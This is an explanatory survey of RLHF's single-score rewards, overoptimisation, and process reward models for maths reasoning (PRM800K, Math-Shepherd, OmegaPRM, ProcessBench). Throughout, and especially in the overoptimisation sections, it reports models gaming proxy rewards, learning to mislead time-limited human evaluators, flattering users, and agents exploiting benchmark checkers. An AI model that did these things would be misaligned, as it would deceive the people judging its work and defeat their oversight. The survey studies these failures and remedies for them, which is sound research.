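# Process supervision and multi-objective reward models as remedies for flawed outcome-based preference training

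## What is lost when training rewards only the judged result

Preference training is the usual way to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that answers requests as people would like. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly according to the second model. This procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It gives each answer a single score, whatever the answer does well or badly along the way. Researchers have proposed replacing that score with separate scores for an answer's intermediate steps or for several of its qualities. The case for either depends on what the single score leaves out.

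### From a comparison to a number

In reinforcement learning the model under training goes by the name of *policy*, a rule for choosing what to do next. For a language model that means choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model that predicts people's choices is the *reward model*. Fitting it takes a rule that connects scores with choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

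P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. The formula has no term for the reason behind a choice, so a person who chose A because it was correct and another who chose it because it was polite contribute the same data.

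The policy then trains against the fitted scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as maximising the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's. The method penalises this movement because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data.

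How a score changes the policy depends on the algorithm. Much recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and GRPO computes for each an *advantage*, its standing relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answer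 more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The advantages would have been 1 and −1 if two of the four had been correct, and there would have been nothing to learn from if all four had been. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this dependence on the group's spread as one of GRPO's biases, because prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong produce the largest advantages.

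When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). A key insight in line two and a useless detour in line nine both receive an advantage of 1.73. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is an old problem in reinforcement learning, known as *credit assignment*. Repetition partly solves it, because over thousands of samples, a step that appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones will be reinforced more than it is discouraged. However, this is slow, and it doesn't correct a bad step that leaves the result unchanged.

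### Two things the number hides

Suppose someone asks how many litres of paint a bedroom needs. The walls measure 40 square metres, including 4 for the door and window, the job needs two coats, and a litre covers 12 square metres. Two coats over 36 square metres come to 72 square metres, which takes 6 litres. Given two answers, the person picks A, which reaches 6 litres in three short lines and adds a friendly note about masking tape. Answer B subtracts the door and window correctly but forgets the second coat, and arrives at 3 litres after a page of text.

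The judge's choice does not show where B went wrong. Training on that choice makes B's correct subtraction less likely, along with its omission of the second coat. An answer could also reach the correct total of 6 litres through two errors that cancel out, by forgetting the second coat and halving the area a litre covers. The proposed remedy is *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each intermediate step. A judge, or a model trained to imitate one, would mark B's subtraction right and the next line wrong.

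When answer A is correct, and also shorter and more pleasant than answer B, a person's choice of A doesn't show which of these qualities they wanted. A reward model trained on many such choices learns whatever predicted them, so if brevity predicted them well, the model will reward brevity. The proposed remedy is a *multi-objective reward model*, which scores each quality separately, with an *aggregation* rule that combines the scores into the single number used in training. Process supervision is still needed to find where the arithmetic went wrong, because a separate score for correctness doesn't identify the faulty step. It can't replace the separate scores, since marking individual steps doesn't show how much the person cared about tone.

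### A checked answer and a preferred answer

*Outcome supervision* is feedback on the finished answer only. It covers two practices that people often conflate. In one, a program computes the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. This is a *verifiable reward*, and the four-answer example above used it. In the other, the reward comes from a person's overall preference, nearly always through a reward model.

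A verifiable reward fixes the quality being judged in advance, so training mainly loses information about the steps. According to Wang and colleagues, the policy can then guess, fabricate reasoning around an answer, or misuse its tools. The check can also miss part of what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build whole programs from scratch, measures this gap with two sets of tests, one that stands for the score being optimised and a held-out set that stands for what the user wanted.

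When training relies on human preferences, the verdict itself may be mistaken. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is, and what the reward model predicts. The person can misjudge the answer, and the reward model can mispredict the person's judgment. These errors typically show up as surface features that accompanied approval in the training data, such as length, an authoritative tone, neat formatting, or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. Most experiments on step scoring use mathematics problems with known answers, where the verdict is usually right even though it doesn't show which steps were wrong, so success there may not carry over to preferences.

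### Overoptimisation

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving, or while harming, what the reward was meant to measure. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when continued training or selection lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to open-ended instructions. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels and optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

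The gold score first rose and then fell. They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues settled on this form with N up to 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, where it still held. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores and less overoptimisation. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

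Noise in the proxy is not enough to make the true reward fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, then choosing high proxy scores means choosing partly for luck. The true reward still rises, but by less than the proxy indicates, as Gao and colleagues show. A decline requires errors that favour the answers towards which optimisation moves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also concludes that an imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. A proxy that is wrong by a constant amount ranks all answers correctly and does no harm. Other imperfect proxies can, depending on conditions, produce steady improvement, the familiar rise and fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by recovery.

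Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

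### Whether people fall for it

Gao's experiment measured the gap between two models, while Wen and colleagues tested human evaluators. The evaluators judged a model's outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for an answer about a long passage or ten minutes for a program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the question-answering task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one based on general chat preferences. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programming set-up rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, rather than using a learned preference. Wen and colleagues chose those tests because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

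The question-answering half of this much-cited result is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model received the question, options and argument but not the passage. The policy's passage was cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Training could therefore reward almost nothing except persuasiveness. When the researchers reran the set-up with general chat preferences, full passages, a newer model and prompts for written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern must have depended on more than the missing text.

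The rebuttal is also limited, because it covers only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues defended the restricted information as realistic for hurried evaluation. Their experiment still seems good evidence about training against a judge who cannot check the answer, but rather weak evidence about preference training in general.

### Where the problem stood in 2026

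Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons over a mixture of prompts that included code and mathematics. They wanted to know how much improvement a given stock of preference data can support. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

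√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

If the achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, then, constants aside, doubling it means raising the number of comparisons, M, to its fourth power, from a thousand to a trillion. The exact curve is uncertain, because for the smallest proxies a plain log M fitted about as well, and squaring the number of comparisons would then be enough. Under either curve, collecting more comparisons of the same kind brings slow improvement. The gold model is again a stand-in for people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy, so the result still needs to be tested with human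 judgments and with a trained policy.

On questions with known correct answers, a model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls sharply. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions with GRPO against a proxy reward improved its proxy score from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 0.43, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Its answers had also grown by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The early drop in accuracy occurred at a KL divergence below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on how far the policy may drift could have prevented it.

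Agents that use tools and run code have more ways to reach a score. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, across five agent benchmarks, confirmed violations generally became more frequent with successive releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not with every release. Because the rates also depend on how many openings each task and its checker offer, the paper treats the trend as descriptive, not as a property of the models themselves.

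## Scoring each step: how it works and what the first two comparisons found

Process supervision requires a judgment on every step of an answer, and people cannot judge steps fast enough while a model is training. Developers therefore train a *process reward model* (PRM) to predict how a person would mark each step. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns only from labels for finished answers. Two early studies compared PRMs with ORMs. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used grade-school word problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), which OpenAI first released in 2023, used competition problems. Both studies used only math problems with known answers, so neither tests human preferences.

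### Building a process reward model

Both groups treated each line of a solution as one step. To get solutions in that form, Lightman and colleagues prompted a model with a few examples, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and briefly trained the model on them. This taught the model the layout and was not meant to teach it mathematics.

People then mark the steps. Uesato's annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and picked out the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something wrong or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counts as correct, and the mistake and everything after it count as incorrect. The work takes some skill, as 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test. The researchers later discarded the labels of 4 of those 21, who disagreed too often with other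 annotators.

Lightman's labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. The labels stop at the first negative mark, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Both kinds of label then show whether a solution is entirely correct or contains a mistake, and the step labels add only where the mistake is. Without an answer key, both also take a human judge about the same amount of work, since judging a solution wrong requires finding a mistake in it anyway.

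The reward model is a language model. After each step it predicts one token, "correct" or "incorrect", and the probability of "correct" is the step's score. An ORM can have the same design and differ only in its labels. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step in the ORM's training data by the final result, so every step in a solution with a wrong answer was labelled "incorrect", even the good ones. At the third line of a solution, the ORM's score therefore estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, while the PRM's score estimates the chance that the first three lines are correct. Lightman and colleagues used only the ORM's prediction at the end of the solution.

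*Math-Shepherd* (2023) trained a PRM on automatic labels instead of human ones. On a question from a Hungarian national exam, the ORM scored a wrong solution higher than a correct one, at 0.84 versus 0.73. The PRM scored the last step at 0.38 in the wrong solution and 0.93 in the correct one.

### Turning step scores into a solution score

To compare solutions, the step scores must be combined into one score per solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, defining the product as the probability that every step is correct. This follows from the chain rule if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Stopping the labels at the first mistake fits this interpretation, because no labelled step then follows an error. Uesato's labels instead indicate whether all the work so far is correct. The last score therefore already covers the whole solution,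 and multiplying the scores would count uncertainty about early steps several times.

The main alternative is the minimum, on the view that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. Suppose a PRM scores four steps at 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90:

- product: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.335
- minimum: 0.40

Both rules give the solution a low score because of its third step, but they differ on long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, even though the PRM gave each step a high score. The table compares several rules on these two solutions and on a short one with a doubtful last step.

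| Rule | 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.335 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The product ranks the short, doubtful solution above the long, sound one, while every other rule does the reverse. Splitting a step in two can lower the product, and solutions are long enough for this to matter. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) used a sample of Lightman's test data in which solutions averaged 7.7 steps and 11.2% of the steps contained errors. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes the length penalty, but a single bad step lowers it less.

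The choice between product and minimum has had little effect on accuracy. In an appendix, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports solving 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the minimum works well in best-of-N, while the product works well in weighted voting, which adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Using only the last step's score worked poorly for PRMs with human labels and much better for reward models whose step labels came from final results. This makes sense because the scores of the second kind of model predict whether the whole solution will be correct.

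Averaging step scores is harder to justify in principle, but it doesn't always do worse in tests. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but adopted the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) ranked models by their average step score, and the weakest model scored about 77% as high as the best because valid steps inside a flawed chain still earned credit. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) still used both original rules, taking the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of score.

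Final-answer accuracy may not show the effect of how step scores are combined. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, took pools of 32 solutions to mathematics problems, deleted one step from a solution, rescored it and returned it to the pool in place of another candidate. Across seven reward models and two datasets, this changed the solution chosen by the product of step scores more often than the one chosen by their geometric mean, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. For the PRM from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, the difference was small and statistically uncertain. On the untouched pools, that PRM's choices were correct on 447 of 500 grade-school problems under either rule, and on 372 (product) and 369 (geometric mean) of 500 competition problems. Yet the two rules picked different solutions on 121 of the grade-school problems and 216 of the competition problems. Checking only final answers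 mostly misses this difference, which matters to anyone who intends to read the reasoning.

### Grade-school problems and the soundness of the reasoning

Uesato and colleagues worked with a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision because the training text contains every step. Another version started from a prompt of five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. At test time, each version generated 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

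Without a PRM, the imitating model got 22.3% of the final answers wrong and the outcome-trained model 23.5%. For final answers on this dataset, a few tokens of supervision per question therefore worked about as well as the hundreds of tokens in a written solution.

The reasoning differed more. *Trace error* is the share of answers with a correct final result whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step. Raters estimated it by checking 200 answers with correct final results from each model. It was 11.4% for the imitating model and 19.8% for the outcome-trained one. One problem that the outcome-trained model reasoned about incorrectly asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, then 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Between those steps, it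 wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", a nonsensical statement that checking only the final answer would miss. Another solution said several times that a class had 3 boys when it had 30, then used 30 in its last lines and reached the right total.

Uesato and colleagues had two raters judge each answer, and the trace errors above are averages over raters. If an error counts only when both raters report it, the figures fall to 4.8% and 7.9%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 18.0% and 31.7%. The imitating model does better under either rule, but the ranges overlap widely. Raters agreed on 87% of the answers, but two people who mark most answers "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the PRM's training data, which included wrong answers, it was 0.915. A wrong answer usually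 has an obvious faulty step behind it, whereas a fault that leaves the answer right is easier to miss or dispute. Human step labels thus seem least reliable when a faulty step still leads to a right answer, which an outcome check cannot catch.

Uesato and colleagues then trained the PRM on 1,560 annotated solutions with 9,856 step labels, all for problems on which the imitating model's majority answer was wrong. Because this was little data, they started from the ORM's weights, so the PRM had already learned from outcomes. They used each reward model to choose among a policy's solutions and to train policies to reproduce the solutions or steps it scored highest.

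| Policy | How it chose its answer | Final-answer error | Trace error (range across raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Trained on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Trained on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Trained against an ORM, no imitation | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
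| Imitation, then trained against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then trained against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Training against an ORM gave the lowest trace error, 3.4%, but this doesn't show that the ORM is better than the PRM, because 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are indistinguishable given the raters' ranges. The training procedures also differed. With the ORM, the policy learned from the best of 96 whole solutions, while with the PRM it built a solution by picking the best of 96 candidates at each step. In separate tests, choosing step by step increased final-answer error, often because all 96 candidates made the same mistake, so this method may have worsened the PRM's results.

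Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, which may explain why it improved the reasoning at all. The predictions also fitted the step labels better at the last step, where no later error remains. The gap therefore does not come only from early steps in solutions that later go wrong, where the outcome label is "incorrect" but nothing in the text yet shows why. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to recognise a correct step more easily than it learns to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

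This would explain the result for the model trained against an ORM without step labels or any human-written steps beyond the five examples in its prompt. Its trace error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% for the model trained directly on final answers. Rewarding the ORM's estimate of correctness produced better reasoning than rewarding correctness itself, apparently because the estimate depended on the steps. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not generalise beyond mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer and outcome labels therefore carry a good deal of information about the steps.

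Reward models also helped the system decide when not to answer. When the imitating model declined the 30% of questions with the lowest PRM scores, its error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The reduction was about fivefold with either kind of reward model, but only threefold for the model trained on final answers. All the models failed on 60–70% of pre-algebra problems from a harder dataset, with no clear pattern by type of supervision.

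### Competition problems and 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on far more data and harder problems. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and built their large reward models from the base version of GPT-4. Their labellers produced PRM800K, which contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The training set included 4,500 problems from MATH's official test set, which left 500 for evaluation. Other researchers adopted those 500 as a benchmark called MATH-500.

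The researchers showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly although their final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, so labelling these solutions was likely to improve it, while labelling random ones would have wasted effort on obvious errors. The researchers retrained the PRM several times as labels came in. They trained the ORM on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, labelled by an automatic check of the final answer. Its training set was about ten times larger than the PRM's.

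For the test, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model chose one solution per problem. The PRM's choice had the right final answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's choice and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions, presumably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look right.

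Lightman and colleagues used the same model to write the solutions throughout and deliberately did not train a policy with reinforcement learning. Their result therefore covers how well a reward model picks from existing solutions, but not what happens when a policy trains against the step scores and can learn to exploit their errors.

The large comparison also leaves it unclear why the PRM won, because the two reward models had different training data. To find out, the researchers ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power. Their large PRM took the place of the human labellers, much as a gold model did in Gao's experiment. Every reward model in the comparison trained on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, and only the source of the labels varied:

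- the large PRM's verdict on each step
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution
- a check of the final answer

The reward models trained on step labels were the best at choosing among 500 solutions, at every size of training set. Those trained on whole-solution verdicts from the large PRM beat those trained on the final-answer check. The researchers attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the check accepts and the large PRM can reject. Because the step labels and whole-solution verdicts both came from the large PRM, the gap between their results should reflect the value of knowing where the error is. This is the best evidence for step labels in either study, although a small PRM may simply learn to copy another PRM more easily.

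The same setup let the researchers measure how much it helps to choose solutions carefully. They used a small PRM to score 1,000 solutions per problem, then built training sets in which 80% were the most convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They estimated that this made each label 2.6 times as effective as under random selection. The estimate compares the slopes of two lines fitted to results from labels produced by a model, not by people, and the result for the largest training set fell slightly below its line. Retraining the selecting model along the way made the process unstable and brought no improvement, though the researchers had expected it to help.

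Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, which were too new for the models to have seen in training. Over 234 questions by the table's count (the text gives 224), the PRM's choices were correct on 72.9%, the ORM's on 63.8% and the majority vote's on 61.3%. The ORM did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics, and led it overall only because of the competition questions. The PRM came first in all four subjects, sometimes narrowly, as in physics, where it beat the vote by 2 questions out of 45. These results extend the finding to new questions and some neighbouring subjects, but only to questions with answer keys.

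### Why the two studies disagree

Uesato and colleagues found that step supervision made little difference to final answers, while Lightman and colleagues found that it helped a good deal. The results conflict partly because they compare different things. The earlier study's 22.3% and 23.5% are for two policies, whereas the later study's 78.2% and 72.4% are for two reward models choosing from the same solutions. The comparable figures in the earlier study are the imitating model's error rates with a PRM and with an ORM, 14.1% and 14.8%. These differ by only about 9 problems in a test set of 1,319, so the studies still disagree.

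Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of supervision. They had about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier study, and in their controlled comparison, a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision gave similar results, as the earlier study had found. The difficulty of the problems probably contributed too. In a short word problem, a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so an ORM can learn to judge steps from results alone. Competition solutions are longer and harder to follow, so labeling a whole solution "wrong" is less help in locating the faulty step. GPT-4's much greater strength as a base model cannot be the main reason, since the small models in the controlled comparison showed the same advantage.

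Only Uesato and colleagues measured the quality of reasoning, so the studies don't conflict on it. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers. Their PRM may have picked solutions with sounder steps, but the 78.2% includes any that reached the right answer by luck.

### The claim of a "negative alignment tax"

An *alignment tax* is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI's announcement of Lightman and colleagues' results, claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". The claim holds only if process supervision is both safer and better at the task, in which case commercial pressure would favour it.

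There is good but limited evidence that the PRM performs better. It selected more correct answers in the large comparison, in the controlled comparison and on the new exams. But these results don't account for the cost of the labels. People had to mark 800,000 steps for the PRM, while a program supplied the ORM's labels almost for free. Lightman and colleagues argue that in harder domains no answer key will exist, and judging a whole solution will take people as much work as finding its first mistake. This is plausible, but the relevant comparison would then be between these two kinds of human label, and neither study made it.

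The claim lacks support on safety. OpenAI's announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to produce reasoning that humans endorse, but the experiments only trained reward models on human judgments of reasoning. They measured neither trace error nor any form of misconduct. Uesato and colleagues did train policies and measure trace error, but an ORM reduced it as much as a PRM did, without needing step labels. They also caution that a model's written steps may not represent the computation that produced the answer, so approved steps give less assurance than they appear to. They further argue that approving individual actions removes an incentive to tamper with the feedback, but this argument is theoretical, and word problems could not test it.

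Mathematics is also the domain most favourable to the claim. Sound steps and right answers nearly always go together there, so a method that improves the steps should improve the score. Uesato and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which an assistant raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Process supervision that stopped the manipulation would lower reported satisfaction, so the tax by that measure would be positive. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics. Two years later, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) observed that the general belief that PRMs are superior still rested mainly on mathematics and closely related tasks.

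### Where these benchmarks stand now

Both datasets have since become too easy to separate the strongest models. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, no longer adds new releases to its *MATH 500* leaderboard. Gemini 3 Pro leads the final ranking, from January 2026, with 96.4%, so a reward model choosing among its answers could raise that score by less than four points. CodeSOTA, another leaderboard site, lists frontier models above 94% on GSM8K. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), developers published no MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, possibly for reasons other than the test being too easy. Researchers still use MATH-500 to study PRMs with weaker generators, such as the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*.

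Newer mathematics tests include problems that cannot be graded by the final answer alone. The MathArena platform, which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes, includes the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems require proofs. A wrong step makes a proof flawed even if its conclusion is true. In MathArena's May 2026 results, the gap between closed and open models is wider on the olympiad and similar tasks than on final-answer tests.

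## Step labels made by machines, and how reliable they are

PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset behind Lightman's results, covers one model's solutions to one set of competition problems. Extending it to new models and harder problems would require hiring people again, and even experts struggle with hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in model-written solutions. The annotators hesitated so much over problems they couldn't solve that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of those for grade-school problems but only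 47.8% of those for the hardest set.

A program can infer step labels from final answers, or another language model can read and judge the steps.

### Counting how often a step leads to the right answer

*Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second language model, the *completer*, continues from the step to the end of the solution N times, and a program compares each ending with the known answer. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by repeated random trials. It yields two possible labels:

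- soft label = number of correct endings / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one ending is correct, otherwise 0

Suppose a solution to the bedroom problem, whose correct answer is 6 litres of paint, begins by subtracting the door and window wrongly, as 40 − 4 = 34. The completer writes eight endings, and six of them correct the subtraction to 36 and reach 6 litres. The false step then receives a soft label of 6/8 = 0.75 and a hard label of 1. A correct first step, 40 − 4 = 36, would receive the same labels if two of the eight endings left out the second coat. The opposite error occurs in hard problems, where a sound step can receive 0 because none of the endings reaches the correct answer.

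Sampling more continuations makes a sound step in a difficult problem less likely to be labelled wrong, but it also makes a wrong step that the completer occasionally repairs more likely to be labelled correct. If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability p, the hard label from N continuations is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, this probability is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen, whether or not the step is sound.

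*Math-Shepherd* compared machine-made labels with human marks on 160 steps from grade-school problems. Hard labels agreed with the human marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and less often with more. That test used a completer with 70 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter completer labeled the training set, using eight continuations per step. Larger completers gave better labels, as did completers already trained on the same questions, so labels on harder or unfamiliar problems are probably less than 86% accurate.

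The resulting PRM nevertheless chose answers well. When choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter model, it picked a correct final answer on 93.2% of GSM8K problems and 44.5% of MATH-500 problems. An ORM scored 91.8% and 40.4%. On MATH, the PRM also beat one trained on PRM800K. The paper suggests this was because PRM800K's human-labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and differed from those being tested, and because the automatically labelled dataset was four times as large.

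### Finding the first error by halving

Running eight continuations from every step of several hundred thousand solutions takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called OmegaPRM that needs less. A PRM needs labels only up to the first error, so OmegaPRM looks for that error by binary search, each time halving the stretch of solution that could contain it.

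In their example, the completer first continues from step 4. A quarter of the endings are correct, so the search treats the first four steps as sound. It then tries step 6, from which half the endings are correct, and step 7, from which none are, so it labels step 7 as the first error. With k continuations from each point tested in an M-step solution, the total number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM. A 16-step solution with eight continuations per point needs about 32 in total instead of 128.

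Luo and colleagues assume for this search that the counts are never misleading, but one misleading count can make several labels wrong. If the completer repairs an early mistake when it continues from the midpoint, the search moves to the second half and labels the mistaken step correct. If the completer fails to reach the right answer even though every step up to the midpoint is sound, the search moves to the first half and labels a sound step there as a mistake.

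OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree so that later searches can start from them. When choosing where to search, it favours continuations that reached a wrong answer from a point where most others succeeded, much as Lightman's group favoured convincing wrong answers. The method produced 1.5 million labels without human marking. The resulting PRM, combined with weighted voting, raised the MATH-500 score of Google's Gemini Pro from 51% to 69.4% and that of the smaller Gemma 2 from 42.3% to 58.2%. Part of each gain must come from the voting, which helps even without a reward model.

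### Testing whether a model can find the error

All these results count final answers. To test whether a model can judge steps, Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from the solutions their annotators had marked. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A model must name the first wrong step or declare the whole solution sound. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step and b is the share of sound solutions it clears, its score is their harmonic mean:

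F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is low when either share is low. A PRM that marks every step as correct judges all the error-free solutions correctly but scores 0, because it finds no errors in the rest.

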